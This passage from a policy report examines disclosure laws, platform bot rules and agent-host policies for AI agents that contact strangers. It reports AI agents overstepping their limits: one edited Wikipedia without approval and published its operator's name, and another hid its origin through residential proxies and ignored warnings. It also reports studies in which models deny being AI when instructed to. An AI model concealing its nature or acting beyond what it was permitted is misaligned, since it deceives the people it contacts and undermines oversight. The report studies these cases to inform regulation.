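The need to prove intent is another obstacle. The law applies to "persons", which include companies but not software, so a prosecutor would have to show what the operator or the host intended. An operator who told an agent to pose as a human freelancer clearly meant to mislead, but one who told it only to earn money, and never learned that it was posing as a freelancer, may have had no such intent.

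The law may not cover email, because it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A comment on GitHub meets that definition. A private email is not public-facing, although a prosecutor could argue that the webmail service it came from is. No court appears to have settled the point.

The law's ban on misleading bots covers small forums as well as large sites. Summaries sometimes suggest that the law covers only very large sites, because it defines an "online platform" as one with at least ten million American visitors a month, but the ban doesn't use that term. The term is used in a separate clause, under which the law imposes no duty on companies that provide services to online platforms.

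The law also doesn't specify who enforces it. Public prosecutors can use California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, which excludes someone who merely read a misleading message. No enforcement action under the bot law seems to have become public in more than seven years. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that state attorneys general may treat an undisclosed bot as a deceptive practice even where no law specifically requires disclosure, though the firm doubts the merits of such claims.

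### California's later bills

In 2025 California Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill that would have removed most of these limits. Whatever the purpose of its message, a bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, answer truthfully if asked, and not try to mislead anyone about what it was.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) sets out amendments that would have made the bill well suited to unattended agents. They put the duty to disclose on the person using the bot, and limited it to bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. They also gave the Attorney General and local prosecutors express power to enforce the law and seek civil penalties. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025 and it did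 not become law (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

California has instead passed narrower laws, including one on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. That law took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike earlier bot disclosure laws, it lets individuals sue, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* puts the damages at $1,000 or more. An agent that sends a stranger one sales pitch is not a companion chatbot, so the recipient cannot sue under this law.

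A second law, AB 1609, requires large private businesses to disclose their customer service chatbots and to give customers timely access to a human. The Governor approved it on 28 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the reason for the law: such chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". But the law protects existing customers of large businesses, and agents like Christopher write to people who are not customers of anyone involved.

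SB 1159, the 2026 California law closest to the problem of agents contacting strangers, doesn't require them to identify themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that state law generally allows any "person" to request public records, comment on proposed rules and appear at hearings. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that the new law excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in several statutes, including those on public records and local government meetings. An agency that gets records requests from a thousand agents, each acting in its own name, should therefore not have to treat them as requests from a thousand people.

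The law will do less about agents that use human names. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward* cites public relations firms that used software to send officials thousands of emails at a time, some in the names of real residents. The new definition helps only after an official finds out that software sent an email bearing a resident's name.

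### Utah, Maine and federal attempts to override the states

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024. Legislators narrowed it a year later, and a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction now has to disclose that use only if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. Stricter rules apply to high-risk interactions in licensed professions such as medicine. The state's consumer protection division can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. Like California's AB 316, the Utah law prevents a business from defending itself by blaming the AI for what it wrote.

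Maine's law, in force since September 2025, forbids using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly tells them otherwise. The business must do so even if the consumer doesn't ask. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice, which the state's Attorney General can pursue. The law doesn't require proof that the business meant to deceive, so it would suit unattended agents better than California's if it were not limited to consumers. An agent offering to fact-check a journalist's article, for example, is selling to the journalist as a professional rather than as a consumer.

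The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, and called for draft legislation to override conflicting state rules.

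An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Displacing the bot laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's Governor was still signing new AI laws nine months after the order.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a much broader rule. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty applies whether or not the agent is selling anything, is meant to mislead anyone or has been asked if it is an AI. The "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. For an agent on a service like iLands, that is probably the host, not the company whose language model the host uses.

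The duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that July, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with one other duty in Article 50, which is to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the obligations cover agents that can interact with people while carrying out a task, for example by managing correspondence or negotiating a contract. The interaction can take place by email, and the agent can start it. Because a provider often can't predict whom an agent will contact, the Commission wants agents designed to identify themselves as AI wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person.

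Providers can choose how to word and present the disclosure. The Commission's example for an agent's email is an AI label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One notice at the start is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose what it is if somebody asks or if the conversation suggests that they are confused. Someone at Rascal wrote back to Valdris without realising that it was an AI. Had the Act applied, Valdris would have had to disclose this if the reply showed the confusion.

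Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would apply this exception only where there is almost no doubt. It covers a code-review tool available only to professional developers, but not an email to a stranger, because people who know that AI agents exist may still not recognise one.

The rule also does not cover text that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The review must actually happen, so a host can't avoid labelling its agents' mail by adding an approval button that nobody uses. Approving drafts without reading them would probably not count either.

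Article 50(1) mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI, but the Commission writes in its guidelines that agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. This would make Article 50 a rule about attribution as well as disclosure. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a host could argue that the Commission has added a duty that legislators did not enact. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. It is also unclear whether a username such as "Maltrix" would satisfy this duty.

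The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a host with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, an option that California's bot law does not offer. These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

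The duty covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, though the Commission would not apply it if that use is only incidental or unforeseeable. A host that lets its agents write to anyone whose address is on the web can foresee that some recipients will be in the EU.

The Act is harder to apply to self-hosted agents. Its exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, but developers who publish only a component of an AI system have no duty under that article. If OpenClaw counts as a component that each user builds into a system, rather than as a system itself, the user might have to build in the disclosure.

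Article 50(4) separately covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI must label the text as AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Rathbun's operator had not read the post about Shambaugh before it appeared, so that exception would not have applied. But the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the operator, an anonymous person running a "social experiment", might have qualified.

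### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer products or services based on generative AI to tell users in advance that AI is involved. It defines a user as someone who receives the product or service. The person who sets up an agent is clearly a user, but a stranger who gets an email from it may not be. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

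China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require services that generate conversational or written text to add a visible label to the text and a hidden one to the file's metadata. A provider can leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record of the request for at least six months. That record could help an investigator find the operator behind an unlabelled email, but only if the investigator could first work out which service generated it.

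### The iLands emails under these laws

Christopher's email to Jonas Kgomo disclosed twice that it came from an AI. Christopher called itself "an independent analyst, an AI to be straight with you", and the last line read "Sent by an AI agent on iLands." Kgomo also describes two emails that the founder of DB Pro, a software product, published on 31 August. One came from an iLands agent called Razzlo and the other from an agent representing a business called Organ, and both emails disclosed that the sender was an AI.

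| Law | Who has to ensure disclosure | When | Does it cover an agent's unsolicited pitch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | When the bot would otherwise deceive someone to win a sale or vote | Only if "online" includes email |
| California's AB 1609 | Large businesses | When a chatbot serves customers | No |
| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks | Only if the recipient is a consumer and asks |
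| Maine | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | Only if the recipient is a consumer |
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider of the AI system | By the first interaction | Yes, and messages that sell nothing |

Christopher's email would have satisfied all the American laws wherever they applied. A regulator might object under Article 50 that the email mentioned AI only after two paragraphs of advice that read like a human consultant's. A label at the top would have prevented that objection. The Commission's requirement to disclose whom the agent was acting for would be a more serious problem, because the email named only the host.

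An agent can disclose a lot about itself without identifying anyone who will answer for it. Kgomo reproduces an email to the philosopher Toby Ord in which the sender, "Sam Ellis", introduced itself as an AI agent and journalist and said that a human operator reviewed its decisions about what to publish. Kgomo notes that this does not mean a human had approved the email to Ord.

An AI label also doesn't reduce the number of messages, so it saves recipients effort only if software can act on it. A standard machine-readable mark would let people refuse all marked agent mail with a single filter, including mail from hosts they had never heard of. The EU's separate marking duty covers text, so it could help, but only if the marks survive in ordinary email and mailbox providers choose to look for them. The filter would also penalise honest senders, because it would block their mail and let through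 mail from operators who left out the mark.

### How often agents disclose what they are

Judging by what companies document, the iLands agents were more open than most products on the market. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Only three of the 30 agents supported watermarks in generated images or other media. The researchers read documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice. Their information also dates from the end of 2025, seven months before Article 50 took effect.

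*RealityTest* (2026), a British government benchmark, tests what language models do when somebody asks whether they are AI. It began with a survey of 784 people in 49 countries about what they would write or say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In others they tried questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and more than a third of the responses contained no explicit probe. Utah's law, which depends on a clear and unambiguous request, would not cover most of these people.

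The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. Depending on the model, they admitted to being an AI 8% to 92% of the time. For six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%. For text, the wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so a host that tested its agents with a few standard questions could easily get a misleading result.

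Instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers told the best performers "Never say you are AI," disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in nearly 90% of cases when it had no role to play, but in fewer than 5% after that instruction. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may disclose more often despite such an instruction.

Giving an agent a profession can make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even if the operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models disclosed almost every time under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% of responses when they had a professional role. On the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed 35.4% of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon 3.8%. Christopher's role as an "independent analyst" is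 the same sort of persona, although Christopher did disclose that it was an AI.

The remedy tested in that study was also a single sentence, which told the models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature. It raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. Two-thirds is still too low for a legal duty that applies to every recipient. A host can do better by having its mail server add the label to every outgoing message, regardless of what the model writes or what the operator has told it. But the host still depends on the model to answer truthfully when a recipient replies to ask whether it is a bot.

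### What disclosure costs the sender

Operators may have a strong financial reason to hide the AI. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues worked with a financial services company in Asia that was phoning customers to offer a loan. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a human caller or a chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot said it was a bot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as experienced staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by nearly 80%. Customers hung up sooner and thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same sort of script.

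A disclosure rule without a limit on volume could lead some operators of email agents to send more unwanted mail. An agent that loses 80% of its sales by disclosing that it is a bot has to send about five times as many messages to sell the same amount, and extra messages cost very little.

The 80% figure may not carry over to written pitches in 2026. The customers in Luo's study got voice calls at a time when few people had talked to a capable AI, and the effect was weaker among customers with more experience of the technology. Later studies give mixed results. Nika Mozafari and colleagues reported in 2022 that telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot reduced their trust when the service mattered a lot to them, but made them more forgiving when the chatbot failed to solve their problem. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for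 various policies. Labelling the arguments as AI-written did not make them significantly less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

The two later studies measured trust and opinions, not purchases, so they don't refute Luo's result. But the finding about persuasion weakens one common argument for labels, that people will discount what they're told once they know it comes from a machine. The better argument is that labels let people decide whether to spend time on a reply. Someone who would help a struggling freelancer may not want to help a program pay for its computing.

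### The free-speech objection

American courts treat compelled speech much like banned speech, so a law that requires a label has to satisfy the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 on these grounds, arguing that requiring every bot to identify itself, and not just deceptive ones, served no significant public interest. It also pointed out that some chatbots only deliver words a person wrote in advance.

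The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that this second point is much weaker for generative AI, because the programmer doesn't choose the words. It cited a 2024 case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the link between a human's choices and the output. The committee conceded that the line is hard to draw. Someone who carefully instructs a model to express their own views may well be speaking through it.

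This reply is awkward for the operator of an unattended agent, who must claim the agent's words as their own to argue that a label interferes with their speech. Rathbun's operator instead denied having ordered or read the attack. An operator who wanted to use both arguments would have to explain why the agent's words were their own speech in a challenge to a labelling law but not in a lawsuit over what the agent said.

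The committee also replied that a label leaves a bot free to discuss anything, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. This reply is most convincing for advertising. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements to prevent deception, provided the burden is not excessive. A short notice on a $20 fact-checking offer should pass that test. A thank-you note or a political message gets stronger protection, which helps explain why California limited its 2019 law to deception meant to influence a sale or a vote.

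When California was debating its bot disclosure law in 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people wrongly accused of being bots might have to reveal who they were to prove they were human. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech since at least 1960, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that required campaign leaflets to carry their author's name. A rule that requires bots to disclose only that they are machines is easier to defend in court than one that requires the operator's name, because it leaves the operator anonymous. However, the name would be much more useful to a recipient with a complaint.

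## Automation policies of platforms, agent hosts and model providers

Private rules on bots often require more than disclosure laws do. California's bot law lets operators stay anonymous, whereas Wikipedia requires them to get permission before running a bot and to link it to their own account. A company can also enforce its rules by closing an account, without going to court. But it can close accounts only on its own service, and it rarely compensates the people an agent has bothered.

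### Wikipedia's approval process

In May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy described bots as needing no further human decisions once they are running. The policy was written with simpler scripts in mind, but the description also fits unattended agents.

A prospective operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. They post a request explaining the task and how fast the bot will run, and other editors can comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, usually arranges a short trial in which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. Approval covers a specific task, so an operator approved to fix broken links would normally need a new approval before the bot started writing articles.

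The bot edits from its own account, which must make clear that it is automated and identify the operator's main account. The operator is responsible for repairing any damage and must answer questions promptly and politely. The bot should not reply to messages about its work, so that other editors don't have to argue with it.

A bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and unless its work is urgent, it must edit slowly enough for people to check its work. Any administrator can block an unapproved bot immediately. Some operators provide a page where other editors can switch the bot off, which the policy suggests but does not require.

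Wikipedia treats every bot account as an alternative account of its operator, so someone with a thousand bots is still one editor. Wikipedia can sanction that editor as well as block the bots. The operator may be known only by a username, which is enough to get a mistake fixed, but anyone seeking damages would have to find out who the operator is.

### TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind

TomWikiAssist, an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 without asking for approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent wrote several articles on AI safety and forecasting before volunteers recognised the style as AI-generated. It then admitted that it was an AI agent and stated on its user page that it took responsibility for the accuracy of its work, although Wikipedia's bot policy assigns that responsibility to the operator.

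A Wikipedia administrator blocked the agent's account for editing without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. According to Gizmodo's summary of the agent's blog, the owner told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles itself and made the changes without human approval.

Editors also tried a "kill switch", a string of characters meant to stop the agent by triggering Claude's safety features. It worked the first time but failed several days later. An editor who searched the agent's public code found that the operator had changed it in between, so someone was evidently monitoring the agent. When an editor asked about the agent's purpose, it also gave a full name for its operator. Nobody could tell whether the name was correct, and publishing it may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. The approval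 process avoids this problem because operators identify themselves by username before the bot starts.

The agent then filed a complaint about an editor's conduct, and Wikipedia stopped it from editing even its own discussion page. It continued to complain on a GitHub blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and hidden its origin with residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, and editors blocked it too. Editors can often spot older bots by their speed, but an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. An agent's operator could then avoid the approval process by not disclosing that the account was automated.

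That month Wikipedia's editors also extended their ban on AI-generated text in new articles to cover existing ones. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Editors can still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing. The guideline sets no specific penalties, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and enforcement still relies on volunteers noticing AI-generated text.

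### GitHub, X, Reddit and LinkedIn

GitHub's terms of service require a human to create every account. They allow "machine accounts", which perform only automated tasks, if a person accepts the terms, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. Each person can have one free machine account alongside a personal one. But a machine account looks like any other account, and GitHub doesn't publish who owns it, so Scott Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward.

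GitHub also forbids using information from its site to send its users unsolicited email. The AI Village's thank-you note to Rob Pike arguably broke this rule, because the agent had found his address on GitHub. But the note was sent through Gmail, so GitHub could have punished Sage only by closing its GitHub accounts.

X's rules come closest to addressing unsolicited contact. Its *Developer Agreement* requires operators to label the account as automated, name whoever runs it in the profile and link it to an account that a human manages. If a user says "stop", the bot must stop immediately. X also requires explicit consent before an automated account sends someone a reply or message. Under X's *Automation rules*, operators who script the website instead of using the official programming interface (API) may permanently lose their accounts.

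In February 2026 X built a limit on automated replies into its API. Software can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the account the software uses, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Such a limit works even if the operator has never read the platform's rules, provided the agent uses the API.

Reddit announced a label for permitted bots on 25 March 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Developers can register an automated account to get the "[App]" label, which has appeared on profiles since 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Reddit doesn't ban people from using AI to write posts, although individual forums can. It looks for signs of automation, such as how quickly an account writes (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*).

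Reddit may require an unlabelled account that looks automated to prove that there is a human behind it. TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026) reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, mentioned "web agents" as a reason for such a check. The first methods were passkeys and Apple's Face ID, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). Reddit wants to confirm that a person exists without learning who it is. This protects anonymous users, but it gives Reddit no name to pass on if the account harms someone. An operator could also complete the check and then hand the account back to an agent.

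LinkedIn's user agreement forbids bots that send messages, add contacts or write posts, and it requires each member's profile to belong to a real person, so labelling an account as an agent's wouldn't make it acceptable. In late 2025 LinkedIn temporarily banned Artisan, a startup that sells AI sales agents. Artisan's chief executive told TechCrunch that LinkedIn had objected to the startup's use of LinkedIn's name and to its data suppliers, which had copied information from the site. LinkedIn apparently did not object to the agents' messages. Artisan made changes, and LinkedIn let it back within weeks.

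| Platform | Who answers | Label | Main limit | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Operator, through a linked account | Account name and user page | Approval for each task; normally 20 edits a minute | Block, and possibly sanctions on the operator |
| GitHub | Person who sets up the machine account | None for machine accounts | One free machine account per person | Suspension |
| X | Operator, through a linked human-managed account | "Automated" label and operator's name | No uninvited replies or messages | Suspension, possibly permanent |
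| Reddit | Account holder | "[App]" | Human check if an unlabelled account looks automated | Restriction or removal |
| LinkedIn | Member, who must be a real person | None, because it bans bots | No automated messages or posts | Restriction or removal |

All five sets of rules are weaker against an agent that finds people on one site and writes to them through another. Jay, the founder of DB Pro, commented on Hacker News, and two agents used the comment to write him sales emails. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, he objects that posting there invites people to talk to him there, not to email him. Hacker News could not have blocked either email because neither passed through it.

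### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

A platform has far more influence over an operator who has an employer and a reputation to protect. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI could persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. For some comments, a model first guessed the age, gender and politics of the person being answered from that person's earlier posts. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

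The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. The researchers said one of them had reviewed every comment before posting it, to make sure it was harmless. The accounts were therefore not unattended agents, and human approval did not prevent the deception. Reddit's systems had caught some of the accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

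The moderators told the forum's users about the study in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company would make formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

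Reddit could have closed the accounts by itself, but the other consequences depended on the researchers having identified their university, which had its own ethics committee and power over their careers. Nobody could have made a similar complaint about Tenner's operator.

### Agent hosts

An agent host can set limits before its agents write to anyone. On iLands, agents can research the web and contact people if they have the relevant capabilities and permissions, according to documentation that Kgomo cites. The host had already restricted its agents in another way. PawLogic describes a daily limit on token transfers between agents, which one group got around by keeping a record of IOUs. But in September Tang was still promising to look at limits on email to strangers.

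Moltbook's early terms show that assigning responsibility on paper can have little effect. In February 2026, the terms made AI agents responsible for what they posted and their owners responsible only for monitoring and managing them. They also allowed each X account to claim one agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents that month, but researchers from the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. That is about 94 agents per owner, so the limit cannot have worked for most agents. Wiz also found no way to tell whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

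Meta bought Moltbook in March. Within days, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions, according to Digital Today. This was a sensible correction, but making users responsible by contract does not by itself identify them.

Services that only supply mailboxes have the same problem. Atomic Mail's *Terms of Use* (2026) make the operator "fully responsible" for an agent's actions, as if the operator had performed them. But an agent can register its own mailbox without a payment card or any check on its operator. It only has to solve a computing puzzle, which takes little computation once but a lot when repeated thousands of times. The terms ban commercial messages to people who have not opted in. If an agent ignores the ban, Atomic Mail can close the mailbox, but a recipient who wants the agent's data needs an order from an Estonian court, and the data may not include a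 name.

AgentMail also lets agents register themselves. Kim's *agent.email* explains that a new agent can email only one person until that person claims it. The person does this by giving the agent a code. This is much safer than letting a new agent write to anyone, but the code proves only that someone can read a particular mailbox, so an agent that already had a mailbox elsewhere might be able to claim itself.

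The *Acceptable Use Policy* of mails.ai is much stricter. It allows messages only to people who have an existing relationship with the sender or the sender's users, and makes account holders responsible for everything their agents send. The company's software looks for signs of unsolicited mail, such as a lack of earlier correspondence between sender and recipient, and can refuse the message or hold it for review. If the software worked as described, it would probably have caught Christopher's pitch before it reached Jonas Kgomo.

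Some sending caps apply to each agent, and others to the customer as a whole. Xobni's *Terms of Service* allow 200 emails a day from each mailbox, but also limit a user to ten a minute across all their agents. The per-minute limit still allows a fleet to send 14,400 emails a day. Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits* give a free customer 3,000 emails a month across its three permitted mailboxes. A paying customer can exceed its monthly allowance for an extra charge. The normal limit of five emails a second across all of a customer's live applications would permit 432,000 a day.

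Nylas reviews an account when its complaint rate reaches 0.1% and pauses it at 0.5%, which is above the 0.3% that Google allows. Nylas counts only complaints that mailbox providers report back individually. Google doesn't report them this way, so a fleet of agents that drew complaints mostly from Gmail users might not trigger a pause.

Other companies mainly protect themselves. Instantly (2026), which sells an AI sales agent, makes its customers solely responsible for choosing recipients and for every message the agent writes. This clause can determine whether Instantly or its customer bears a loss, but it can't remove a recipient's own claim against Instantly, because the recipient never agreed to it. Twilio, by contrast, requires consent before most mail, and each sender must get its own, so a host could not collect one consent and share it among forty operators.

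### Model providers

Model providers' rules apply wherever an agent sends its messages. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits automated spam and using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human. It also requires public-facing chatbots and agents to disclose that they are AI. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 ban spam, deceit and impersonation, and its consumer terms forbid presenting a model's output as human-written. Google's policy of December 2024 also bans spam, and prohibits impersonation or false claims of human authorship that are meant to deceive. None of the three companies specifies how many messages count as spam.

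A model provider can sometimes connect accounts that look unrelated on a posting platform. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a post. Anthropic could see the instructions behind the accounts, which looked to other users like separate people. OpenAI similarly cut off AkiraBot through the key its operator used to call the model.

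Most of the bans these companies publicise involve fraud, hacking or covert political influence. It is unclear whether an operator would lose access just for letting an agent send polite pitches to hundreds of professors. A provider might not notice, since each request would look like ordinary help with an email.

Operators can also switch between providers, as Rathbun's did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *Import AI 443* that it will be impossible to control such agents through companies' own platforms once freely downloadable models are good enough to run them. Some of these models are already good enough, including Kimi K2.5, which ran most of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. But Clark's prediction goes too far for agents that contact the public, because they still need a mailbox or an account, and the companies that supply these can close them.

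### Are platforms the best enforcers?

Unlike courts and regulators, platforms can stop an agent quickly without finding its operator. It is hard to measure how often they do this. Foundation reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for spam and other harmful bot activity, but that figure excludes the accounts Reddit misses.

In 2024 Kristina Radivojevic, Paul Brenner and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested how eight platforms, including X, Reddit and LinkedIn, enforced their bot policies. They tried to publish a harmless post on each through an AI-driven bot, and succeeded on all eight. Facebook, Instagram and Threads resisted most, suspending some of the researchers' accounts before a post got through. The test did not show how long a more active bot would have lasted, and it predates the changes at X and Reddit.

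Those changes have not solved the problem either. In July 2026, five months after X restricted replies through its API, the company removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Many were trying to build followings that would attract paid promotions, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026).

Replacing a banned account costs very little. In a study published in 2025, Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of getting a fake account through a platform's text-message check. The average was about 26 cents with an American phone number and 10 cents with a British one. An operator could replace a thousand banned accounts for a few hundred dollars, unless the platform recognised the new ones. A ban is a bigger loss when an account has taken years to build a reputation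 or a following, but an agent sending first messages to strangers may need neither.

Platforms may also have financial reasons to tolerate agents. X pays some users according to the attention their posts get, which gives those users a reason to automate. At its launch, AgentMail listed Gmail's "restrictive rate and sending limits" among the problems it would solve. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta expects Moltbook's team to open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses.

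Profit also gives a site that sells advertising good reason to remove bots that drive away the human readers it needs. Digg, a would-be competitor to Reddit, shut down because it could not control the bots overrunning it (PoweredbyAI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026)). An agent host's customers are the operators, and the people who get the emails pay it nothing. The profit objection is therefore stronger against hosts than against posting platforms, although a host does risk having its mail blocked by mailbox providers.

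Stricter enforcement also affects people and bots that do no harm. In May 2026 X's systems blocked some very active users for supposedly malicious automation, including at least one who complained about paying for a premium account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In March 2026 Sohom Datta objected on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for developers, to new limits on automated requests to Wikipedia and its sister sites. Datta said the limits would slow down bots doing essential moderation work, and that adapting those bots could take a week.

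Wikipedia's approval process protects useful bots by letting their operators explain what the bots are for. But each request takes up volunteers' time, and an agent with an open-ended goal has no fixed task for them to approve. X's rule lets a bot reply only to people who call on it, which requires no reviewer. If the rule holds, agents can send no uninvited replies, however many of them are running, whereas email has no such built-in limit.

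## Linking an agent to the person who runs it

A platform can stop an agent without knowing who runs it, but somebody who wants a correction or compensation usually has to find the operator. That takes two links, one from the message to the agent that sent it and another from the agent to a person or company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a legal case has to combine the two. A court can do little with proof that a certain agent wrote a post, or with a list of agents' owners, unless it has both.

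In the 2026 cases, the link between the agent and a person was usually missing. Scott Shambaugh found this with the agent MJ Rathbun, as did Jonas Kgomo with the agent Christopher.

Operators can register their agents in advance, which creates a record linking each agent to the person who runs it. Without registration, investigators have to trace the agent after a complaint, using records that companies already keep. Registration burdens every operator, including the many who will never cause a complaint. Tracing avoids that burden, but the investigator starts with little more than the agent's messages.

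### Agent identifiers and Binding Agent ID

An agent identifier is a name or number that stays with an agent wherever it acts. Several schemes for issuing these identifiers exist or are in development. The Agent Name Service, for example, lets software look up an agent by name, much as DNS does for websites, and AgentFacts attaches a verifiable description of what the agent can do.

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that agent identifier schemes make agents easier to find and check but don't tie their actions to a human who could be liable. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about the protocols in use a year later. These can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. A car's number plate is useful because a government register links it to a keeper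 and the police stop cars without plates. Agent identifiers mostly lack an equivalent register and enforcement.

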